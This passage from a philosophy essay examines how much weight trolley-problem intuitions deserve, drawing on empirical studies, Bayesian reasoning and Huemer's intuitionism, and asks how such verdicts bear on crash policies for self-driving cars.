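Both stories stipulate that killing the one raises the number of survivors from one to five. By participants' average estimates, turning the truck would raise the expected number from about two to about four, while pushing James would leave it at about two. Someone who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would therefore have good reason to turn the truck and hardly any reason to push James. In the car story, 73 per cent of participants who had to choose between the two options thought it morally better to kill the one, compared with 41 per cent in the hostage story. Once Shou and Song took the probability estimates into account, the remaining difference between the stories was not statistically significant.

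People gave similar estimates whether they were asked before or after choosing. The estimates were also similar when the story offered a third option that harmed nobody, which most people took. These results make it less likely that people adjusted their estimates to justify their choices.

Shou and Song add that almost everyone's estimates favoured killing the one, even among those who rejected the killing, so other considerations must also have affected the verdicts. Their conclusion may be right, but their printed formula exaggerates the advantage of killing because it subtracts the chance that the five survive without the killing. A count of expected survivors should add that chance.

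In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found the same disbelief in seven studies with 968 participants. People replaced the stipulated outcomes with their own estimates, which influenced their verdicts. The researchers warn that a feature such as intention may affect verdicts partly by changing how likely the outcomes seem. This gives some support to Berker's suspicion that people regard pushing a man off a bridge as riskier than the experimenters intended.

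Other experiments suggest that disbelief has a modest influence. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, people who found the stated consequences more plausible were more willing to accept the sacrifice, but plausibility accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in moral judgements (a correlation of 0.18) and 5 per cent in choices of action (0.22). Setting the dilemma in the pandemic made it more realistic but did not change people's responses. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, some participants read a scenario explaining that the sacrifice would work and was the only way to save the group, while others read the dilemma without the scenario. The scenario made people more willing to carry out the sacrifice but no more likely to judge it acceptable.

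How much a reader's doubt about a case weakens her verdict as evidence depends on which verdict the doubt favours. A reader who doubts that the man's body will stop the trolley has an extra reason to condemn pushing him. She may be judging a case in which he probably dies for nothing, so her verdict is weak evidence against the view that we should save the most lives. Another reader might doubt that torture would make a terrorist talk, but still judge that his captors may torture him to save a city. Removing her doubt would only make the torture easier to justify, so the doubt does not weaken her verdict.

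Transplant does badly on this test because readers may doubt that all five operations would succeed, or that patients would go on trusting the hospital, and both doubts count against operating. Switch does better, because doubts about whether the switch will save the five count against the usual verdict that the bystander may throw it. But a reader who imagines that the workman on the side track could jump clear has an extra reason to approve of throwing the switch.

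### Verdicts and conduct

Some researchers have avoided imaginary outcomes by making people act. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages connected to an electric-shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the machine would apparently give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The experimenters did not shock any mice. Sixteen per cent of the students did not press the button. Of 83 students who only read a description of the experiment, 34 per cent said they would not press it.

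All the students had also judged ten trolley-style dilemmas. Their judgements did not significantly predict what they did with the real mice. However, students who had been more favourable to sacrificing one person felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner.

A laboratory does not remove disbelief either. On average, the students were 55 per cent sure that no shocks would follow, though their level of scepticism did not alter the results. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted hypothetical choices about mice but not real ones, but the critics Evans and Brandt showed that the difference between these two associations was not statistically significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that they had tested too few people to settle this point and called their experiment "far from conclusive".

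Bostyn and other colleagues later ran two studies with real shocks, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. The 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or have a third person shocked instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict what they did, though only moderately. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

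After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mainly to share the pain more fairly. Some gave reasons that trolley cases rarely allow for. One thought the two people sitting together at least had each other, while the third suffered alone. Another preferred to leave the matter to fate, which had decided who sat where.

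These reversals differ from framing effects because the facts had changed. By the second round, some volunteers had already suffered and others had not. A participant could believe, without contradicting herself, that she should redirect the shock the first time and leave it alone the second. A one-off trolley case gives no guidance about the second choice because it leaves out what happened to the people in it earlier.

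A small experiment in virtual reality found a much larger gap than the one in the mouse experiment. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) put 20 people in a simulated Footbridge and gave them ten seconds to decide whether to use a joystick to push a large man. Seventy per cent pushed him. Among 20 others who read the case, 20 per cent called pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. But those in the simulation also heard a voice suggest pushing the man and the people on the track shout for help, and they knew nobody could die. Pucci and Gagliardi list later virtual Footbridge experiments, some with gaps at least as large and others with much smaller ones, such as 54 per cent against 41, and 43 against 31.

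A gap between verdict and conduct does not by itself show that the verdict is false, because a verdict concerns what someone may do, and people often do what they believe is wrong. If a man reads his partner's messages while believing he should not, that does not show that reading them is permissible. In the mouse experiment, moreover, the students who read the description said whether they would press the button. The difference between 34 and 16 per cent is therefore evidence about how well people predict conduct, not about whether they judged the act correctly.

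Conduct can still give us a reason to reconsider a verdict. The sight of five live mice may have made students appreciate how much pain was at stake. But the countdown, or the experimenter standing behind them, may have hurried them into pressing. We have to decide which influences improved their judgement before we can use their behaviour to correct anyone's verdict. Realistic stories raise the same difficulty. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* cites evidence that people are more willing to break a moral rule when a dilemma is plausible, but notes that this does not show which answers are less biased.

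### Testing a belief or modelling a choice

In *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Guy Crain (2023) argues that trolley cases misrepresent moral life in three ways. They concern high-stakes decisions that most people rarely face. They barely describe the agent, so readers fill in the details, and the resulting picture of a typical moral agent excludes many real people. They also present a decision as isolated, free of outside influence and made with full self-awareness, which few real decisions are.

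Stoner and Swartwood reply that invented cases are tools for testing beliefs, not models of real choices. They compare these cases to drug trials. A trial does not resemble the conversation in which a doctor and patient choose a treatment, but it improves the beliefs the doctor brings to that conversation.

The main example is Unger's case of Bob, who has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti parked just beyond the end of a railway siding. He can save a child from an oncoming train by diverting the train down the siding, where it will destroy the car. He lets the child die, and nearly everyone condemns him. Few people will ever face Bob's choice, but many believe that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers, and this affects how they budget each month. The case gives them a reason to revise that belief.

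Stoner and Swartwood consider whether a case needs to describe its agent. They invent a transplant surgeon called Sara, with two children, student debts and a strained relationship with her parents, and ask whether she may murder one person to save five patients. Her biography makes no difference to the answer. But they admit that their students often fill in sparse cases from their own experience, and that these additions sometimes reverse the verdict the author expected. They blame such failures on poorly described cases. This is fair, but it means an author has to find out what other people add to a case, because she cannot learn this from her own reading of it.

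They answer the objection about high stakes with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens an empty door from the other two and offers the contestant the remaining one. Many people think that switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, it seems obvious that the contestant should switch, and this helps people see that she should also switch when there are three. With *n* doors, the first choice is right with probability 1/*n*, so switching wins with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is two-thirds for three doors and 99 per cent for a hundred.

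This example also shows that readers can add details without noticing. The calculation is correct only if Monty knows where the prize is and deliberately opens empty doors. If he opens doors at random and all happen to be empty, the chances are even, whether there are three doors or a hundred. Stoner and Swartwood do not mention this condition, so readers who find the answer obvious have supplied it. As with Jim's captain, the right choice depends on another person's knowledge and intentions.

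We can safely reason from the extreme version of the Monty Hall problem to the ordinary one because the same formula covers both. Moral philosophers have no such formula connecting Bob's choice about his car to a household's decision about giving to charity. Bob would certainly save the child if he gave up his car, and nobody else can. A donor to a foreign charity has to consider whether the aid will work, who else might give, and how local governments will respond. Anyone who applies the judgment about Bob to the donor has to argue that these differences don't matter.

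Scientists say an experiment has internal validity if its result comes from the factor under test, and external validity if the result also holds outside the laboratory. A thought experiment lacks internal validity when the verdict comes from something readers have added, such as a suspicion that the gangster will shoot the hostages anyway. It lacks external validity when readers judge the described case correctly but real cases differ from it in ways that matter. Stoner and Swartwood's comparison with drug trials therefore supports only part of what they need, since a doctor whose patients are over eighty still has to ask whether a drug tested only on people under fifty will work for them.

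How realistic a case needs to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Stoner and Swartwood illustrate this with the ticking bomb, a story in which torturing a terrorist is the only way to save many people. Most readers judge that torture would be permissible there. If they are right, the story refutes the claim that torture is wrong in every possible situation, because a single exception is enough, however unlikely. But Stoner and Swartwood call it a "gross abuse" of the story to conclude that real governments should have torture available.

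A narrower claim is harder to refute with an invented case. Someone may claim only that governments should never torture because torture is unreliable and spreads easily. The ticking bomb case is not an exception to this claim, because those facts don't hold in it. Outlandish cases have the same limitation. Thomson imagined spores that settle in furniture and grow into people. A verdict about them could count against a principle meant to cover every possible person, but not against one that depends on how human beings actually come into existence.

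Even a counterexample to a universal claim needs a true verdict. Allman and Woodward doubt that intuitions about cases like the spores reflect anything morally important, because nobody has learned from similar events. Stoner and Swartwood likewise require that a verdict survive reflection, and acknowledge that some stipulations are too hard for readers to imagine. An unrealistic case can therefore serve as a counterexample if readers have good reason to trust their verdict and either accept the case's stipulations or reach the verdict despite doubts that count against it.

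Anyone using an abstract case to guide action has to restore the uncertainty, the other options, the history and the likely reactions, and then check whether the verdict still holds. Allman and Woodward illustrate the risk of not doing so with American officials who authorised harsh interrogation in Iraq and said they intended it for a limited number of controlled situations. The officials failed to foresee that it would lead to widespread and purposeless cruelty, as has usually happened when governments have authorised torture.

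## How much weight a doubtful intuition deserves

Someone who distrusts trolley intuitions can still give them some weight. A kitchen scale that is often wrong by 50 grams can still show whether a bag holds one kilogram of flour or two. Probability theory can describe how much an unreliable intuition should change someone's mind.

### The likelihood ratio

An intuition is evidence for a moral claim if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

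likelihood ratio = (probability of the intuition if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the intuition if the claim is false)

A person applies the ratio by stating her confidence as odds and multiplying the two. Suppose she starts with no idea whether pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong, so her odds are 1 to 1, but then pushing him seems wrong to her. If the chance of her having this intuition is 0.7 when pushing is wrong and 0.4 when it is not, the ratio is 1.75. Her odds become 1.75 to 1, a probability of about 64 per cent. With chances of 0.6 and 0.55, the ratio is about 1.09 and the probability rises only to about 52 per cent.

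All figures of this kind are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often people have an intuition when a moral claim is false, and doing so would require an agreed list of moral answers. The calculation is still useful because it shows which discoveries about an intuition would matter most. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo suggests trying a range of values instead of relying on one. If the chance of having the intuition is between 0.6 and 0.8 when the claim is true, and between 0.3 and 0.5 when it is false, the result falls between about 55 and 73 per cent.

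Yeo's probabilities describe the confidence of a person who does not know whether a moral claim is true. Such a person can ask how likely an intuition would be if the claim were false, even if, as many philosophers think, a true moral claim could not have been false. Similarly, someone who has not multiplied 17 by 23 can ask how likely a cheap calculator is to show 391 if the answer is some other number.

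Yeo uses the ratio to analyse debunking arguments, which try to lower our confidence in a moral belief by explaining where it came from. In his example, people have an intuition 90 per cent of the time when a claim is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false. From even odds, this intuition raises the probability of the claim to 90 per cent. If people have the intuition half the time even when the claim is false, the probability rises to only 64 per cent. If they instead have it only half the time when the claim is true, the probability still rises to 83 per cent. An intuition that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false does not change the probability.

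We have especially strong reason to discount an intuition when we learn that we would have it whether or not it was true. On Greene's explanation of Footbridge, our intuition against pushing the man comes from a learned aversion to violence, which we would feel even if this push were one of the rare justified ones.

Yeo takes framing effects as a reason to think that people often lack an intuition when the claim is true. But a frame that prevents some readers from having a true intuition can also give others a false one. Suppose 20 per cent of readers follow whichever of two equally common frames they see, and the rest have Yeo's original rates. The share of readers who have the intuition then falls from 90 to 82 per cent when the claim is true, and rises from 10 to 18 per cent when it is false. The intuition now supports the claim to 82 per cent instead of 90. Framing on this scale moderately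 weakens an intuition that was otherwise good evidence.

Learning that an emotion caused an intuition does not settle how much weight the intuition deserves. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, points out that a thermometer reading can be evidence that a room is hot without making it hot. An emotion might likewise be evidence that an act is wrong without making it wrong. Killoren adds that open-heart surgery disgusts him but does not seem wrong to him, so whatever people feel about pushing the man must differ from that disgust. That difference may still have nothing to do with whether pushing is wrong.

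Weak evidence can also be enough to act on. Killoren imagines a coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time. Nobody should believe that the next toss will be heads, but someone who has to bet should bet on heads. The same reasoning would apply to an intuition that was only slightly better than a coin toss, provided that no better source of information was available and the two possible mistakes were about equally bad. Someone who is 52 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible should not eat it, because being poisoned would be much worse than going without it.

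### Many people with the same bias

When one person's intuition is weak evidence, asking more people can provide much stronger evidence if their errors are independent, because the likelihood ratios then multiply. Ten people who share an intuition with a ratio of 1.75 give a combined ratio of about 269, enough to raise a probability from 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem of this kind in 1785. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose 1,000 people judge a moral claim independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they divide 550 to 450. The odds in favour of the majority are then more than 500 million to one. Such an even split could not justify that much confidence, so the assumption of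 independence must be wrong.

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even secret votes are correlated when voters share misleading evidence or a way of thinking. Readers of Footbridge all read the same story, and many were raised to abhor violence.

Suppose that when a certain moral claim is false, a shared bias leads everyone to accept it 40 per cent of the time. Unanimous agreement then has a probability of at least 0.4 if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. From even odds, unanimity raises the probability of the claim to 71 per cent at most, however many people agree. The 40 per cent figure is invented, but any shared bias sets a similar limit.

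Asking more people reduces the effect of individual mistakes, such as misreading the story. The encyclopedia describes a revised version of Condorcet's theorem in which larger groups still do better, but can only become "as good as the facts" that all the voters rely on. If the way philosophers write their cases misleads most readers in three cases out of ten, the majority will be wrong in those cases even when the group is very large.

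Agreement can even count against a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates what happens when several witnesses pick the same suspect from a police line-up. In its example, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and witnesses then pick him 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. From even odds, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94 per cent, but ten raise it only to about 58. Ten witnesses rarely all pick the same suspect from a fair line-up, so complete agreement suggests a biased one. The paper relates this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

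Agreement deserves much more trust in an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008). A detective separately interviews six people who saw a getaway car. Two report the same number plate, and the other four report four different ones. Although most are wrong, the two who agree are probably right, because two people would almost never guess the same wrong number. Huemer concludes that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might recognise them by how well they fitted together.

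A question about a trolley case usually has only two answers, so people who get it wrong agree with each other. Huemer also thinks the main biases in moral intuition skew it in predictable directions. This makes the biases easier to detect, but mistaken intuitions may then fit together as well as accurate ones. To find the accurate ones, he considers what each intuition is about as well as how well it fits with others.

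### The intuitions that Huemer keeps

Huemer believes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that we know about them through intuition. He also accepts that evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest distort many intuitions. He proposes to discount intuitions with signs of such a bias and keep the rest. An intuition deserves less trust if it:

- is peculiar to one culture, or flatters that culture at the expense of others;
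- favours behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce;
- favours the person who has it.

Natural selection would have favoured parents who had the intuition that their own children matter more than strangers, whether or not it was true. Huemer expects his method to overturn much of conventional sexual morality. He also prefers a large body of intuitions that support each other to any single one, however strong it feels.

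Discounting an intuition does not establish its opposite. Most people condemn the brother and sister in Haidt's story. If they learn that evolution gave them an aversion to incest, they lose a reason to think the act wrong without gaining one to think it permissible. The intuition's likelihood ratio moves towards 1, the value at which it would support neither view.

Huemer thinks that intuitions about particular cases are especially prone to emotional and evolutionary bias. People have strong feelings about concrete acts, and natural selection could easily have shaped their reactions to them. Very general principles arouse less emotion, and our ancestors probably did too little abstract thinking for evolution to have given us views about them. But people tend to accept a general claim after thinking only of typical examples, and so overlook exceptions. Moderately general principles, such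 as that adultery is wrong, are prone to both bias and overlooked exceptions.

Huemer gives most weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgements can fit together but don't imply that any particular thing is good or bad. One is that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Another is that two things alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. He thinks we can understand why such principles must be true, and he finds it hard to see how culture or self-interest could have produced these intuitions.

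This special trust in formal intuitions gives only limited help to the pessimistic solution to the trolley problem. It covers the claim that a moral difference must rest on some other difference, but not the claim that Switch and Footbridge do not differ in any way that matters, because that is a judgment about which facts matter. The second claim might still pass Huemer's other tests, but a pessimist cannot defend it just by pointing out that it is general.

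Even a formal principle can be too broad. One of Huemer's examples is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. But suppose two drugs would each poison a patient if taken alone, but would cure her if taken together. It seems wrong to give her the first and wrong to give her the second, yet right to give her both. Huemer also states a more careful version, which says that doing both is wrong if A is wrong and B is wrong given that one does A. The drugs don't contradict this version, because giving the second drug is right once the patient has had the first.

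Huemer uses these principles to question the rule against harming one person for the slightly greater benefit of another. In his example, one act lowers Ann's well-being by one unit and raises Ben's by two, and a second act lowers Ben's by one and raises Ann's by two. The rule seems to forbid both acts, yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben each one unit better off. A defender of the rule can reply that harming Ben is no longer forbidden once the first act has benefited him. Huemer does not settle the question and offers the example only to show how formal intuitions could overturn a popular moral belief.

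### General intuitions as condensed case intuitions

One objection to relying on general intuitions is that they may only be summaries of case intuitions. Perhaps people think hair colour is irrelevant to who may be killed because they have judged many cases involving people with different hair, and it never seemed to matter. If so, a philosopher who rejects case intuitions but relies on general ones is still relying on case intuitions.

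A defender of general intuitions can answer that the doubts about trolley cases concern a small and peculiar group of intuitions. If a general intuition summarises thousands of judgements about ordinary life, a few bad ones about trolleys will hardly affect it. General intuitions about what matters in trolley cases also conflict with people's intuitions about the cases themselves, so they don't merely summarise those intuitions.

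This answer works well for hair colour, which people encounter in every kind of situation. It works less well for principles about killing a few people to save many, because ordinary life provides few examples to condense. And if a general intuition does come from ordinary cases, people have reason to trust it about those cases but need a further reason to trust it about Footbridge.

The objection also raises a problem of double counting. If the intuition about hair colour summarises a thousand case intuitions, it adds no evidence beyond them, just as a written summary of an interview with a witness does not add a second witness.

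### When a case refutes a principle

Other philosophers reverse Huemer's preference and hold that we should accept a general principle only until a case refutes it. Huemer supplies a good example for them, the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This sounds obvious, but it loses its appeal once people imagine two assassins firing at the same man. The faster bullet causes his death, yet he would have died without it because the other bullet would have hit him.

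People may also consider a general principle calmly because they have not noticed what it implies. Huemer contrasts the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable with the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it. He thinks emotion is less likely to bias our view of the principle. But the philosopher Michael Tooley used that principle to defend infanticide, so a reader who accepts it without thinking of infants has judged it with less information than one who considers them.

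Foot's principle and the usual verdict on Switch cannot both be true, so someone who is 70 per cent sure of one can be at most 30 per cent sure of the other. Probability theory does not favour either side in such conflicts, and which one she should doubt depends on how good the evidence is for each.

Huemer suggests that we can recognise a principle worth keeping by whether it still seems true after we hear an apparent counterexample. People drop the claim about causes when they hear about the two assassins, but they call an apparent counterexample to the formal principle about "better than" a paradox, because the principle still seems true. The impression that it makes no moral difference whether a man falls through a trapdoor or from a push does quite well by this test, since it tends to persist after someone learns that people judge the two acts differently. But a visual illusion also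 persists after we learn that it is an illusion, so persistence is only modest evidence of truth.

### Reflective equilibrium with weights

Reflective equilibrium does not require favouring general judgements over particular ones, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may bring either kind to it. Huemer complains that philosophers usually settle conflicts by counting intuitions and comparing how strong they feel. The alternative is to weight each intuition by its likely reliability.

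Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether pushing the man in Footbridge is morally worse than dropping him through a trapdoor. Pushing seems much worse to her, but she also has a somewhat weaker general intuition that the method makes no difference. If she sets the likelihood ratios by how strong each intuition feels, she might assign 4 to the case intuition and 3 to the general one. Her odds that pushing is worse become 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent.

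She then reads the evidence that people learn from ordinary violence to be averse to pushing, and would feel that aversion here even if pushing were no worse. She reduces the ratio for her case intuition to 1.2 and leaves the other at 3. Her odds become 1.2 to 3, so her confidence that pushing is worse falls to 29 per cent. The case intuition still counts, since without it her confidence would be 25 per cent.

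Next, she considers two murderers, one who pushes his victim off a cliff and one who opens a trapdoor under his victim. They seem equally guilty. If she gives this intuition a ratio of 2 against the claim that pushing is worse, her confidence falls to 17 per cent. But if her general intuition only summarises judgements like this one, she has counted the same evidence twice and should stay near 29 per cent.

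The weight we give intuitions also affects how complicated a moral theory should be. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* describes his comparison of moral theories to curves drawn through data. A scientist with precise measurements may bend the curve to pass close to every point, but if the measurements contain large errors, she should draw a simpler curve and let some points lie off it. Similarly, the more error we expect in case intuitions, the less reason we have to add a distinction to a principle whenever a new trolley case conflicts with it.

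Fitting a simple curve to measurements helps most when their errors are scattered. If a faulty instrument makes every measurement too high, the curve will be too high as well. A simple moral theory that fits most of our intuitions can likewise inherit a bias that most of them share, so we still have to look for particular biases.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of the method, in which a thinker adjusts her commitments and her theory in turn until no change brings an improvement. She does better when the theory is systematic and accounts for her commitments, and worse the further she moves from the commitments she began with. Beisbart and colleagues found that this process can improve a person's commitments. The model could be adapted to weight commitments by reliability, so that abandoning a less reliable one counts less against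 the thinker. Giving up her verdict on Footbridge would then count against her much less than giving up her belief that it is wrong to torture a child.

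## From a verdict about a case to a design rule for self-driving cars

An engineer may have decided how much weight the usual verdict on Switch deserves and still not know how a car should steer. Philosophers have proposed three ways of getting from a trolley verdict to the behaviour of a car:

1. copy the verdict to a crash that resembles the trolley case;
2. use the verdict to test a rule that someone has proposed for the car;
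3. draw a principle from verdicts about many cases and apply it to the car.

People in several American cities now ride in taxis with no driver, though in 2022 a philosopher could still reasonably say that nobody knew whether self-driving cars would ever arrive. Waymo, which runs many of these taxis, reports 92 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

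Driverless cars can still face crash dilemmas, in which every available manoeuvre risks serious harm to someone. Their makers can't avoid having a policy for these dilemmas. Hübner and White (2018) observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether its makers planned the reaction or it follows from how the car normally drives.

### Copying a verdict to a similar crash

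Some imagined crashes closely resemble trolley cases. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends describe a car that can avoid a group of pedestrians only by turning and killing someone on the pavement, much as the bystander in Switch can turn the trolley. They also describe an out-of-control empty car that will hit five pedestrians unless a second car, with one passenger, drives into it. Using the passenger's car as a barrier resembles using the man's body to stop the trolley in Footbridge.

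Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair imagine almost the same collision in a 2025 book on regulating crash dilemmas. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that they conclude a car may turn to avoid the greater harm but may not sacrifice the passenger. These are the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge.

Anyone who copies a verdict in this way assumes that the trolley case and the crash do not differ in any morally relevant respect. They usually differ in several respects:

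| | Trolley case | Crash dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | Months or years before the crash |
| Who decides | One person | Engineers, managers, lawyers and officials |
| Relevant facts | The few that the author lists | Anything about the road and the people on it |
| Responsibility | Set aside | Courts and victims ask who caused the danger |
| Outcomes | Certain | Probable at best |
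| Other people | Stay where they are | React to the car and learn how it behaves |
| Occasions | One | Every similar encounter of every car with the same software |
| Danger to the decider's side | None, for a bystander | The car's own passengers may be hurt |

Some of these differences might be harmless. Having months to decide, for instance, may help engineers decide better without changing what the right decision is. Others clearly matter. The people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, whereas a crash often begins with someone's recklessness. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Kamm and Kauppinen both think this can affect who should bear the risk.

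Nyholm also recalls that students often ask whether someone who pushed the man in Footbridge would go to prison, and that teachers usually tell them to set the question aside. Legal responsibility was unavoidable in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona.

Basl and Behrends reply that a thought experiment can include such facts. Its author could give the switch an 80 per cent chance of working, or state who would be legally liable. But a reader who judges the altered case is forming a new verdict, so an engineer who uses it is no longer copying the verdict about the familiar case.

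In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that cars will often face such choices. A trolley-like crash has to be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose whom it harms. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that could hit a wall instead. At low speed, the car may have time to choose, but hitting the wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian could be fatal. At a speed high enough to kill either of them, the car probably can't steer in time. If the car's systems have failed, it may have no control at any speed.

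*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues from the physics of vehicles that the best response to all these supposed dilemmas is an emergency stop. Himmelreich is more cautious, because the answer depends on engineering facts that he does not claim to settle. He also accepts that even rare situations will occur eventually and that a car needs some way to respond to them.

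### Two people in a car or one cyclist

These doubts are strongest about choices between certain deaths. A car needs less control to shift a moderate risk from one person to another. Suppose a car with two people in it is blocking the lane of an empty driverless taxi. If the taxi brakes and stays in its lane, each of the two people has a 2 per cent risk of dying. If it swerves, it will miss them but expose a cyclist to a 3 per cent risk of death.

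The expected number of deaths is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 if the taxi stays in its lane and 0.03 if it swerves. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying in the lane would lead to about 4,000 deaths and swerving to about 3,000.

The figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who took control after a car on the left moved abruptly towards the test vehicle. The collision that followed injured a motorcyclist.

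People can accept the usual verdict on Switch, that it can be right to redirect a danger towards fewer people, and still reject the swerve. Suppose causing a death by redirecting a danger is *w* times as bad as causing one by letting the danger continue. Turning the trolley is the lesser evil if *w* is below 5. Swerving is the lesser evil only if 0.03*w* is less than 0.04, so *w* must be below about 1.33. Someone who thinks that redirecting a danger makes a death twice as bad can consistently turn the trolley and keep the taxi in its lane.

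The engineer also has to decide who may be exposed to risk. The cyclist's 3 per cent risk of death is higher than the risk to either person in the other car. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed that a car should choose the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. The lowest chance of survival is 98 per cent if the taxi stays in its lane and 97 per cent if it swerves. Leben's rule therefore keeps the taxi in its lane, which would result in about 1,000 more deaths than swerving over the 100,000 encounters.

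Lawlor (2022) would also reject the swerve, arguing in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He bases this conclusion on how morality and the law distribute responsibility, and he reaches it even while assuming that we should turn the trolley in Switch.

A rule fixed in advance also differs from a single act. In one encounter, the swerve will most likely kill nobody. But an engineer who sets a rule for 100,000 independent encounters can be almost certain that between 2,800 and 3,200 cyclists will die. We could describe her as imposing a small risk on each cyclist or as choosing about 3,000 deaths. We can't learn from Switch which description matters morally, because the bystander acts once and knows the result.

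Whether the rule is fair depends partly on how people travel. If everyone were equally likely to be the cyclist or either person in the car, swerving would reduce each person's average risk per encounter from about 1.33 to 1 per cent, so everyone would have a reason to accept it. But a person who always cycles would face a 3 per cent risk in each encounter instead of none, while people who always travel by car would get all the benefit. Cyclists who learned about the rule might also avoid the taxis or give up cycling, which would change the numbers again.

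### Testing rules and drawing principles

The taxi example shows why an engineer can't derive a design rule directly from the verdict on Switch. Trolley verdicts could still help her test rules or find principles, and Keeling (2019) defends both uses in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He agrees with the critics that trolley cases make poor instructions for cars, partly because a car may not know how many people are involved in a collision.

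Keeling thinks trolley cases can be relevant even if no car is ever in one. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law describes the behavior of many real gases fairly well. Similarly, a simplified case may show how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible, and that feature may matter in real crashes too.

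Julian De Freitas and two colleagues wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Keeling tests this statement, which he takes to mean that harm is the only thing that matters. If that were true, the surgeon in Transplant should kill one patient to save five, which most people reject. Keeling adds a case closer to driving, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car could brake and let him kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, so he concludes that it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

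If the verdicts are true, this is a fair test of a rule that tells cars only to minimise harm. It is less fair to De Freitas and his colleagues, because avoiding harm can be a driver's main safety goal without being the only thing that matters morally.

Trolley cases might also supply a principle. Keeling's examples are Foot's distinction between killing and letting die, and Kamm's principle about how a death may be connected to a rescue. He wants philosophers and engineers to use such principles when they discuss a design, but he doesn't expect a car to reason with them.

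Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids had objected in 2016 that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers by separating two parts of a decision. In the standard theory of choice under risk,

expected value of a manoeuvre = sum over all possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Keeling thinks that trolley cases remain relevant when there is risk. Risk enters an expected value calculation through the probabilities, but nobody can do the calculation without first deciding what is valuable, and trolley cases help with that decision.

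His answer works if everything that matters can appear in cases with certain outcomes. But a cyclist whom the taxi nearly kills may have a complaint even if she is unhurt, because someone exposed her to danger for other people's benefit. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include having been at risk, but nobody in Switch is merely at risk, so we can't learn from that case how bad it is. Keeling accepts that trolley cases cannot settle the whole question of design, and the badness of being put at risk is one part they don't settle.

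Both uses also depend on the verdicts being good evidence. If trolley intuitions follow morally irrelevant factors, as Kagan suspects, then a rule's agreement or conflict with them may be poor evidence of whether it is correct. A principle with independent support, such as Kleingeld's prohibition on using people without their consent, is less vulnerable to this problem. It would rule out using the passenger's car as a barrier, but would not by itself rule out the taxi's swerve, because the taxi does not use the cyclist to save anyone.

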